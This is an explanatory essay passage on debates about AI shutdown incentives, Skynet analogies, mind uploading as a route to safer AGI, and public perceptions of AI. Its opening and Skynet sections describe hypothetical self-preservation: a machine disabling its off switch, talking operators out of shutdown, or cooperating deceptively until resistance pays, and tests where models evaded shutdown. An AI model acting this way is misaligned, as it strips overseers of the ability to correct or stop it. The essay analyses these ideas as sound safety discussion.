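LeCun first pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on. Bostrom had considered a similar case, a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count as long as it had no better use for them. A designer could prevent this by penalizing the machine for extra effort, but would have to think of doing so beforehand.

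LeCun mainly argued that designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way of adding more later. Leaving them out would be like building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and he expected the specialised machine to win. Zador added that people might retaliate, so killing them would be a risky way to make sure an errand got done. Retaliation and guard machines both raise the penalty for disabling the switch, perhaps well past 50.

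Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why it had needed to stop. The example supports both men's arguments, because Facebook chose a bad objective but then noticed the problem and changed the objective, as LeCun said people would.

Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. If so, they disagreed less about Russell's logic than about how likely engineers were to get the objective wrong and how much risk was tolerable. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, found good points on both sides but so much confusion that the exchange might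 disorient a newcomer.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since made the sceptical case in more detail in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026). He compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because people choose which systems to keep and favour the obedient ones. In the full essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress), he recommends goals that apply only while the machine is running and that remain subject to further instructions. He also suggests setting the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

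Boudry's rule would reverse the worked example, since disabling the switch would be worth nothing and leaving it alone would still be worth 50. But resistance is hard to define. The rule might cover tampering with the switch but not talking the operator out of using it. In that case, if persuasion is certain to work and also reduces the payoff by 5, the machine can still get 95.

Boudry points out that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, explains that the program's goal has meaning only within the moves it searches, and unplugging the computer is not one of those moves. This is true of chess programs, but Omohundro's robot makes plans about the physical world, which includes people who might unplug it. The practical question is whether developers will build machines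 of that kind, and with what limits.

Geoffrey Hinton still makes this argument, in nearly the same terms as Omohundro, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that a person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world. She is right, but one reason is that people care about many things besides the coffee, and a machine would need some equivalent. Tests in which models evaded shutdown don't settle the matter either, since in one of them the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs.

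### How close Skynet comes to the argument

Skynet's motive is closer than its reputation suggests to that of a robot Omohundro described. In the 1984 film, Skynet sees all people as a threat, and in the 1991 film it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. The characters who explain this don't mention hatred in either film. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes a passage in which Omohundro considers a robot that expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. He wrote that the robot would develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", which is much the same as the 1991 plot on a smaller scale.

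However, the chess robot protects itself so that it can play chess, whereas the films show no purpose for Skynet beyond winning the war. The films also leave out the danger from a machine that people have never threatened. Bostrom wrote that human beings might be a threat to a superintelligence but "certainly constitute physical resources", and that a machine might destroy them while collecting matter and energy. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) compares this to the fate of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out without intending to.

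Omohundro's argument leaves room for something like revenge. In his 2008 talk, he credited Carl Shulman with the idea that a machine might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge and let others know, so that they would be afraid to harm it. It would then punish an attacker even when doing so left it worse off. Omohundro treated this as an odd case, and the machine would still have adopted the desire because it calculated that doing so would deter attacks.

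The most misleading detail in the 1991 film is probably the moment Skynet becomes self-aware, at 2:14 a.m. The researchers' argument requires only that a machine can predict what will happen to its goal if someone switches it off. The machine may need a model of itself to do that, but it doesn't need feelings. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI can't be conscious" among the objections raised by people who doubt the danger. Someone who takes the film as a guide might also conclude that there is nothing to worry about until a machine becomes self-aware.

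Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thinks a machine could care about surviving only if it had to work constantly to hold itself together, as a living body does. Such a machine, in his view, would make a poor servant and might refuse to go to Mars because of the danger. He may be right about what caring requires, but the machine in the worked example disables its switch without caring about anything in his sense.

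Robot bodies matter even less. Skynet's worst attack is nuclear, and the robots hunt the survivors. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias calls the question of whether AI can control a body "a red herring", since a computer can obviously fire a missile. LeCun said in the 2019 debate that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He was arguing that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable, but his example also supports Yglesias's point, because a virus has no limbs.

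Still, the danger could include armed machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a scenario in which AI systems seek influence. A journalist took this to mean that the systems would persuade people to do what the systems wanted, and Christiano replied that he had also meant control of the military. His correction appears in a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good.

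Skynet turns from a new computer into an enemy in less than a month. The calculation in the worked example would be the same for a machine that took ten years to become capable of disabling its switch. But speed determines how long people have to notice a bad goal and correct it. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, are known for a scenario fairly close to the film, in which a single system quickly outgrows human control. In one of Christiano's scenarios, people come to rely on AI systems, and society breaks down when the systems fail.

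The film is least reliable about whether people could fight back. Skluug concedes that its war is a broadly fair fight and that the machines never do anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. The post calls the real risk "worse than Terminator" in this respect.

Skynet also attacks almost as soon as it can. A machine that weighed the consequences would cooperate while it stood to lose too much by resisting, and stop once it found a way to resist with smaller losses. In the worked example, the same machine with the same goal leaves the switch alone when disabling it would lose 60, and disables it when that would lose 40. Bostrom made this point about a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might work peacefully with people for as long as that produced the most digits, then turn on them when it expected to calculate more without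 them. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that a machine's goal was safe.

### The case for and against Terminator analogies

Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, wrote a 2016 report for policy makers after years of organising conferences and a book in which supporters and critics of predictions about superintelligence answered each other. He argues that critics too often attack the plots of films, when nearly all serious authors reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to humans. He asks in his summary that the debate not "be derailed by fantasy the likes of Hollywood's *Skynet*". He cites only two press articles in which critics attributed film plots to researchers, so he doesn't show how common the mistake was.

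Yudkowsky had made a different complaint in 2007, about what he called generalization from fictional evidence. If someone hears about a plan to build a very intelligent machine and objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, they are treating the film as a historical precedent. A screenwriter picks one course of events because it makes a good story, and doesn't say how probable the others were. He also thought that starting with a film leads people to ask who would win a war against robots instead of what kinds of mind could be built.

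He is right that *The Terminator* is not evidence about real machines. But a story can help explain an argument without being offered as evidence. Wiener used *The Monkey's Paw* this way, and skluug proposed roughly the same use for *The Terminator*. skluug's post responded to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had said on a podcast that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. skluug quotes both films' explanations of Skynet's motive, neither of which involves loathing, and suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague. skluug suspected that many advocates disown *The Terminator* mainly because they fear sounding crazy. This could backfire, because they then describe something that sounds very much like the film.

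skluug claimed no expertise, and acknowledged in *Followup on Terminator* that some of the objections were valid. The follow-up also gives the comparison that Piper preferred, which was with the cigarette company Philip Morris. A company that goes on selling a harmful product for profit is a good illustration of indifference. It is a poor illustration of a machine that nobody can switch off.

Yglesias took up skluug's case and added that the films are realistic about politics. In the 1991 film, Sarah Connor thinks she can prevent Skynet by destroying the research that leads to it. In the 2003 film, she turns out to have only delayed it, which Yglesias thinks is what would happen when rival armed forces are all afraid of falling behind. He also writes that Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats, though Reese never says this. The addition is natural because the argument about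 AI risk depends on the system having a goal, and the film doesn't give Skynet one.

Yglesias and skluug describe Skynet's motive more accurately than Eden, who calls Skynet malevolent although the explanations in the first two films don't support him. Their case is weaker as advice on explaining AI risk. Yglesias recommends the comparison only if the speaker makes clear that the worry is about Skynet's decision, not androids with shotguns. The speaker would also have to explain that the machine need not be conscious and might give no warning. Neither side tested what people picture when they hear the comparison.

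## Mind uploading as the benign alternative

The Skynet story sets people against machines. Some writers who were sure that machines would overtake humanity thought people might be able to become machines themselves. If software could think like a particular person, the first superhuman minds could be former humans, with human memories and loyalties. The idea attracted people who hoped to live forever, and later some who feared AI and saw uploading as a safer way to build it.

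### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

After a two-day workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a technical plan that researchers still use. It has three stages:

1. Scanning: technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair, so the images must show even smaller details. The process destroys the brain.
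2. Reconstruction: software follows each nerve cell, or neuron, from slice to slice. It finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, and estimates how strong each connection is.
3. Simulation: a computer stores the state of every neuron and repeatedly works out how each one changes in response to the others. The program also needs a body, simulated or robotic, so that it can perceive things and act.

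Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation from an ordinary simulation. Suppose a brain has a state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

Here *f* describes how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next, and *g* describes how that state produces speech and movement. A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but an emulation must also change state according to the same *f*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

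Emulating a brain would not require knowing how it produces intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without understanding how the program works. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small parts such as cells and synapses.

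Mind uploading works only if engineers can safely ignore everything below some level of detail. Software that imitates an old computer keeps track of its bits and ignores the electrons in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a similar cut-off, and accepted that emulation would be infeasible without one. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants guessed that a model would have to include individual firing neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. Two thought it might need details of protein complexes, at least at first.

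### Joining the machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought uploading to a wide audience in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to surpass people, and saw them as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and take it further. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the progress of machines with evolution. Industrial machinery was then about as flexible as a single-celled organism, and he thought robots would learn like mammals within the next half-century.

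People who saw intelligent machines as their children would still die, and Moravec wanted his readers to have a chance of living in the new world themselves. In his best-known scenario, which the essay *Pattern Identity* retells, a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and a computer builds a simulation of that layer. The patient is awake and can press a button to try the simulation in place of the tissue. When she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the simulation to a new body.

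Moravec's procedure is gradual because many people feel that a copy of them would be somebody else. His patient never loses consciousness, so there is no obvious moment when she dies. But if the surgeon had scanned her brain without removing any of it, there would be two of her at the end, and the one on the table would have gained nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. The question matters much less to people worried about AI than to anyone considering the operation, because a copy with the same motives should behave the same way in either case.

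Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the merger sound more comfortable in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to link people's brains to computers, and the artificial part of each mind to grow until it did most of the thinking. He thought the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading and put the singularity at 2045. In his account, machines never defeat humanity because people are largely machines themselves by the time machines far surpass biological brains.

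Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the books by Moravec and Kurzweil express religious hope in technical form. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world, expected God to replace it soon, and believed that the faithful would enter the new world in perfected bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the corrupt world is biology, with its slow thinking, illness and death, and the perfected body is a machine. Geraci found the same pattern in the work of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicted that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions. The same kind of story can therefore include both catastrophe and the promise of heaven, as the Book of Revelation does.

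Geraci's comparison helps explain why the books promise so much so soon. It doesn't show that uploading is impossible, because people can hope for something on religious grounds and still be right that it is technically possible.

### Two kinds of singularity

By the time researchers began to discuss these predictions at conferences, "singularity" had acquired two nearly opposite meanings. Eden calls one the singularity of artificial superintelligence, in which machines become smarter than people and might destroy them. The other, which he traces to Kurzweil, is a singularity of enhanced human beings. Writers usually present it as a utopia in which technology has freed people from disease, ageing and hunger.

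Eden thinks this ambiguity "caused endless confusion" and made the whole debate look less respectable. A critic can answer a warning about dangerous machines by making fun of people who want to live for ever. One popular joke calls the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief that faithful Christians will rise to heaven. The joke fits Kurzweil's hopes, but Eden reports that critics use it against predictions of artificial superintelligence. His evidence that journalists mix up the two meanings is weak because it consists of the same two press articles he cites for the confusion with film plots.

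Uploading doesn't fit neatly into either category. An upload begins as a human being, which puts it on the hopeful side, but it is also software that someone can copy, speed up or edit.

### The case for uploads first

Some people who feared the first kind of singularity hoped that uploading could make it safer. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman developed this argument at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gave a talk on it in 2011 (MIRI, 2014). In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said uploads were attractive because they were "a relatively known quantity" compared with designed AI. She expected uploads to go on to build AGI, but thought they might do it more carefully than biological people would.

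Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Workshop participants at a singularity conference are not a cross-section of neuroscientists or AI researchers, so the poll shows little beyond the view's popularity in that circle.

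The argument depends on four claims:

- an upload starts with the motives of the person it copies;
- those motives are safer than the ones engineers would give a designed machine;
- researchers can develop uploading without first producing some other kind of AGI;
- society can cope with minds that copy themselves and run very fast.

### Whether an upload would keep its original's motives

An upload would have human motives only if the copy was accurate, and the hardest part to copy may be the way a brain changes. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay by a writer who posts as djbinder, scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds or seconds. They know much less about how connections between neurons change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Microscopes that can show individual synapses in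 enough detail also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse again the next day.

Small chemical differences can greatly affect these changes. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines interfere with memory. djbinder therefore expects that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble the original person but drift away from them, as a person might after years on a drug. A worse error might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Hanson similarly worried in 1994 that models with faulty hormonal control of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

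Even if every upload were a perfect copy, the values of uploads in general might come to differ from those of people today. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever a copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Suppose lawyers earn $200 an hour, running a copy costs $10 an hour, and she would be content with another $5. She would keep agreeing to copies until competition between them had pushed the wage down to about $15. Lawyers who wanted more would lose their jobs to her copies.

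Lenders would also look for people like her, because they would be the most likely to repay the cost of a new brain. After many rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from a few people with unusual values, who worked hard for little and enjoyed life even when it was hard. The values of the whole population could therefore change without any upload changing its mind. Hanson thought uploads might come to see deleting a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

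### Whether human motives are safer

A designed machine could have almost any goal, but an uploaded person would probably want familiar things, such as company, comfort and respect. This is an advantage because people have long experience of human motives and have built laws and institutions around them.

Uploads would have human minds, and some humans have been tyrants. Salamon told her audience that uploads would share human values, but added that this had downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers. LeCun and Zador point out that AI systems didn't evolve as animals did, but uploads would be copies of brains that did evolve that way. An upload would therefore be far more likely than a chess program to fear being switched off, and might well be ambitious too.

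Because an upload is software, its owners would have unusual control over it. Salamon pointed out that they could save a copy of someone at a moment of peak productivity and restart it whenever the person's mood changed. They could also test the copy repeatedly in the same situation, resetting it each time, and give it a job only when they knew how it would behave. She compared the result to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates can always be watched, and recognised that people might object on moral grounds. These methods would make an upload easier to trust with a dangerous job, but a dictator could also use them to keep an official permanently loyal.

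djbinder doubts that uploads would be more trustworthy than AI systems at all. Developers can inspect the internal workings of a language model more easily than those of a brain, and will have spent much more effort on testing it. Nobody knows how an ordinary person would behave after waking up as software, perhaps with thousands of copies and a great deal of power. Salamon's "known quantity" is a person in a human body among other people, and an upload would be in neither situation.

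### Brain-like AI on the way

Uploading would have to arrive before designed AGI for the plan to work. Sandberg and Bostrom's point that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it gave some reason for hope, since research that didn't explain how intelligence arises would be little help to people designing AI. But they also listed AI among the possible uses of partial results. Salamon recognised that uploading needs better computers, brain imaging and models of how neurons work, all of which would also help people build AI based loosely on the brain. She was least sure about the part of the plan that required uploading to come first.

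In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom took seriously the possibility that researchers might learn enough from the brain to build an intelligent machine, but not enough to copy anyone. Daniel Eth, an applied physicist at Yale, reviewed the options in 2017 and reported Bostrom's view that such "neuromorphic" AGI was the least safe of three routes, because it would be messier than AGI that people designed from scratch and, unlike an upload, wouldn't have the values of a particular human being.

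Bostrom also pointed out that uploads would only postpone the arrival of designed AGI, so people would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Some made-up numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that building AGI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of uploads carries a 5 per cent risk. If *r* is the risk from AGI once uploads are there to help, the total risk of going through uploads is:

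0.05 + 0.95*r*

This is below 20 per cent only if *r* is less than about 16 per cent. Now suppose that half of all attempts at uploading produce neuromorphic AGI first, with a 30 per cent risk. The total becomes:

(0.5 × 0.30) + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95*r*) = 0.175 + 0.475*r*

Uploads would then have to reduce the risk from later AGI to about 5 per cent for the plan to be worth trying. The plan would still appeal to someone who thinks building AGI directly would almost certainly end in disaster, but not to someone who thinks that risk is small.

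The speed of AI research in general has turned out to be a bigger obstacle to uploading than neuromorphic AGI. Even *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post in favour of uploading on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats uploads as a long way off but AGI as possibly very close. djbinder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and thinks that even a superintelligent AI would probably need about a year to produce the first human upload, partly because neurons grown in the laboratory take one to three months to mature.

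### Speed, copies and stolen minds

Much of both the hope and the fear about uploads comes from the fact that software can run faster on a faster computer. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a year, and could do a year's work, in about 8.8 hours.

Salamon used this speed to show how uploads might help with AI safety. She imagined an arms race in which one country is four years ahead, as she said the United States had been with the atomic bomb. If that country's researchers were uploads running at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safer AI before anyone caught up.

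In 1994, Hanson calculated that an upload might have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 of normal height, that moved about 260 times as fast as a normal human body. It would use 16 watts, enough to make it glow, and might prefer to live under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day.

Present-day computers are far slower. djbinder assumes that a program must update each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and that all the processors must finish one step before any starts the next. At *N* times human speed, each step can last only 100/*N* microseconds. Each processor in djbinder's design would need about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons. At five times human speed, it would have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it would have 10 microseconds, too little even for the calculation. At 1,000 times, it would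 have 0.1 microseconds, less than a signal needs to cross the network and return.

| Speed relative to a human | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time during a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 (largest simulation, 2024) | 120 years | 12 days |
| 5 (djbinder's approximate limit) | 73 days | 20 years |
| 260 (Hanson, 1994) | 34 hours | 1,040 years |
| 1,000 (Salamon's example) | 8.8 hours | 4,000 years |

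The limit of about five times human speed applies to current processors and networks, and purpose-built hardware might raise it. But twenty extra years is a much weaker reason to delay AGI than four thousand. Cost is also a problem. djbinder estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 specialised AI chips, at $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour's human work would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. These figures are rough, and djbinder produced some of them with help from the AI model Claude. If they are anywhere near right, copies could not compete with Hanson's lawyer on cost until hardware becomes vastly cheaper.

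Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, or "ems". The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people, and biological humans live on their investments. His colleague Bryan Caplan, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), says he usually dismisses Hanson's research as impossible and then thinks about it for years.

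Hanson was fairly optimistic about how society would cope. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares or property could be better off without working. Governments could tax uploads to compensate people who hadn't saved. He didn't expect a revolt, and compared the idea to short people banding together to kill everyone tall. He argued that short people don't do this because they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. He concluded that the safest policy was to let uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise.

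Salamon emphasised that copies of one person may find it unusually easy to cooperate, which the comparison with short people leaves out. A million short people would have to agree on a plan and keep it secret, whereas a million copies of one ambitious person might all think of the same plan. She mentioned that a single "clan" might take over by economic means or by hacking.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) also focuses on hacking. It concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing power from theft, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if they couldn't. A thief with enough stolen processors could run an army of copies. Hanson feared for the uploads themselves, because pirates who stole a single copy of someone might mass-produce it and torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

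Hanson thought uploading would probably be safer if it came early, and so did Eckersley and Sandberg. While computers are slow, there can be only a few uploads and they can't think very fast, so society has time to adjust. This conflicts with Salamon's plan, which needs plenty of fast hardware to give careful researchers four thousand years of thinking time in four years. Uploads running that fast would leave everyone else less time to react to them.

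### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet fully emulated a whole animal. Maximilian Schons co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation and published an essay alongside it, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press). He argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, the effects of hormones and of some cells other than neurons, and changes in the wiring as the animal learns. He knows of no model that has all four.

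The fruit fly shows how far the work has got. In 2024 scientists completed a map of one fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A group at Berkeley used the map to build a model and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a software copy of the fly's brain to a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The simulated fly can walk, turn and groom its antennae, but it can't form memories because the model's synapses don't change. By Schons's standard it isn't a full emulation, although it shows that a wiring diagram alone accounts for a surprising amount of behaviour. A map of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September.

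Work on larger brains is much further behind. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and researchers have modelled only parts of its brain. For the human brain, the nearest thing to a complete model is a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors. It took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so although the model had roughly the right number of neurons, it couldn't contain that person's memories.

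Zanichelli and colleagues report rapid progress in mapping, with the cost of reconstructing one neuron falling from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording what neurons do is harder, and no method can yet capture every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

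Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion, djbinder estimates. At current rates, twenty microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A newer method swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses, and it might eventually reduce the cost to about $4 billion. Both methods scan dead brains. Nothing like the hand of Moravec's surgeon exists, and djbinder suspects that physics rules out scanning a living brain in enough detail.

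Some people are preparing for uploading anyway. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes the American company Nectome, which preserves brains with chemicals and cold in case future technology can recover the information in them. In 2015 researchers showed that the technique could preserve the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains. The technique can't revive a brain, and nobody has read a memory from a brain preserved this way.

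Forecasts are correspondingly vague. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible. Schons suggests that it could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. He took up the subject because he hoped emulation would make AI safer, but he is now less certain that it will, given how fast AI is developing. He puts more weight on emulation's value for medicine and for understanding the brain.

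### Uploading in films and television

Filmmakers have been less hopeful than Moravec and Kurzweil. In *Transcendence* (2014), Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher whom anti-technology extremists shoot with a radioactive bullet. His wife Evelyn and a friend upload his mind before he dies. The upload connects itself to the internet, makes a fortune, and builds a laboratory under a desert town. It heals sick and injured people with microscopic machines, but it can also control the people it heals and speak through them. The government and the extremists join forces to destroy the upload with a computer virus.

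The characters spend much of the film arguing about whether the upload is really Will. The ending suggests that it is, and that he was trying to heal the planet because Evelyn had wanted to. If so, his human motives survived the copying and still led him to take over people's bodies without asking. The film makes uploading frightening even if its most controversial technical assumption, that the upload is really the same person, is true.

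In spring 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell began an op-ed about AI by noting that *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, perhaps the worst in history. Their argument was about Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require uploading. They noted that Vinge had called the result a singularity and that Depp's character calls it transcendence.

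The op-ed therefore used a film about the second kind of singularity to warn about the first. The film makes this easy, since Will uses the word "singularity" in a lecture on intelligent machines before anyone uploads him. Eden quotes the scientists as warning of "the worst thing to happen to humanity in history", but they had written that AI could be the best thing or the worst. The op-ed shows that the film gave the scientists a good occasion to write, but not that it had made them worried.

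Two later episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* show how much depends on the circumstances of the person uploaded. Hughes and Eisikovits list one of them, "San Junipero" (2016), for their podcast listeners in *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*. In it, old and dying people visit a simulated seaside town where they are young again, and after death they can live there permanently. Yorkie, who has been paralysed for forty years, chooses to stay, and Kelly, who loves her, hesitates for a long time before joining her. They are happy, but in the last scene a robot arm slots their two small storage devices into a wall of thousands, and their happiness now depends on whoever runs the building.

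In "White Christmas" (2014), a company copies a woman's mind to run her house, because the copy knows her preferences, such as how she likes her toast, better than anyone else. The copy believes she is the woman and refuses to work. The man training her speeds up her time so that she spends three weeks in an empty room while a few seconds pass for him. He then makes her spend six months there, after which she is desperate for something to do. Police later obtain a confession from a copy of a murder suspect. An officer then sets the copy's clock to a thousand years a minute and leaves it running over Christmas, so the copy will spend nearly three million years alone if he takes two days off.

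## What films and news coverage did to public expectations

There is little sign that watching science fiction turns people against AI. Critics of the Skynet image usually say it has frightened the public, which would mean it changed what people expect of real machines. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find out whether it did. Their surveys show that people readily picture AI as a robot, but few mention the Terminator unless the conversation leads them to it.

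### From a film to an estimate of danger

The usual explanation has four steps:

1. A film gives its viewers a vivid picture of a machine that kills people.
2. Newspapers and websites reuse the picture, so even people who never saw the film recognise it.
3. When someone mentions AI, the picture comes to mind quickly.
4. People take the ease of remembering it as a sign that the danger is real, and overestimate it.

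The last step relies on what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash may feel that flying has become more dangerous. But the crash really happened, and viewers know that Skynet's war did not, so they could remember the film well and still give it no weight when judging the risk from AI.

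George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in the 1970s from research on television violence. They proposed that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as their media portray it. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres. Someone who watches science fiction every night for years might come to expect machines to rebel, even if no single film made much impression. The theory could also predict the opposite, because science fiction has plenty of helpful machines, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

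A survey can show that viewers and non-viewers hold different opinions, but it can't show that the viewing caused the difference. Suppose a town has 100 people who love gadgets and 100 who don't. Of the gadget lovers, 80 watch science fiction and 70 per cent support AI. Of the others, 20 watch science fiction and 30 per cent support AI. Suppose also that the films have no effect on anybody. Support for AI is then:

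- among the 100 viewers: (80 × 0.7) + (20 × 0.3) = 62 per cent
- among the 100 non-viewers: (20 × 0.7) + (80 × 0.3) = 38 per cent

A researcher who knew nothing about the gadgets might conclude that science fiction had raised support by 24 points. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and education, but not for those they haven't thought of. Interviewing the same people twice helps show whether the viewing or the opinion came first.

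Also, few people have avoided the story altogether. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If the Skynet image affected nearly everyone about equally, a comparison of heavy and light viewers would miss the effect.

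### What people picture when they hear of AI

In *Scary Robots* (2019), an early British survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal questioned 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. They asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but the question had more or less given them the title.

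In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that AI brought to mind (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Robots came up 554 times. The Terminator or Skynet came up 35 times, more than any other fictional example but in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Fifty-six people said that AI would take over or end the world, at least 21 of them without naming the Terminator or Skynet.

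The number of people who associate AI with killer machines depends heavily on how the question is asked. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Asked to describe AI in one word, 37 per cent gave an answer such as "robot" or "android", and fewer than 7 per cent gave a worried one such as "evil" or "creepy". But when respondents were given a list of images of AI from entertainment, 43 per cent chose killer robots and 53 per cent chose helpful ones.

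Films are probably one reason people mention robots so often. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives three reasons why fictional machines so often look human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own shape. They also imagine the machines doing human jobs. Finally, film and television need bodies to show on screen, preferably ones that actors can play.

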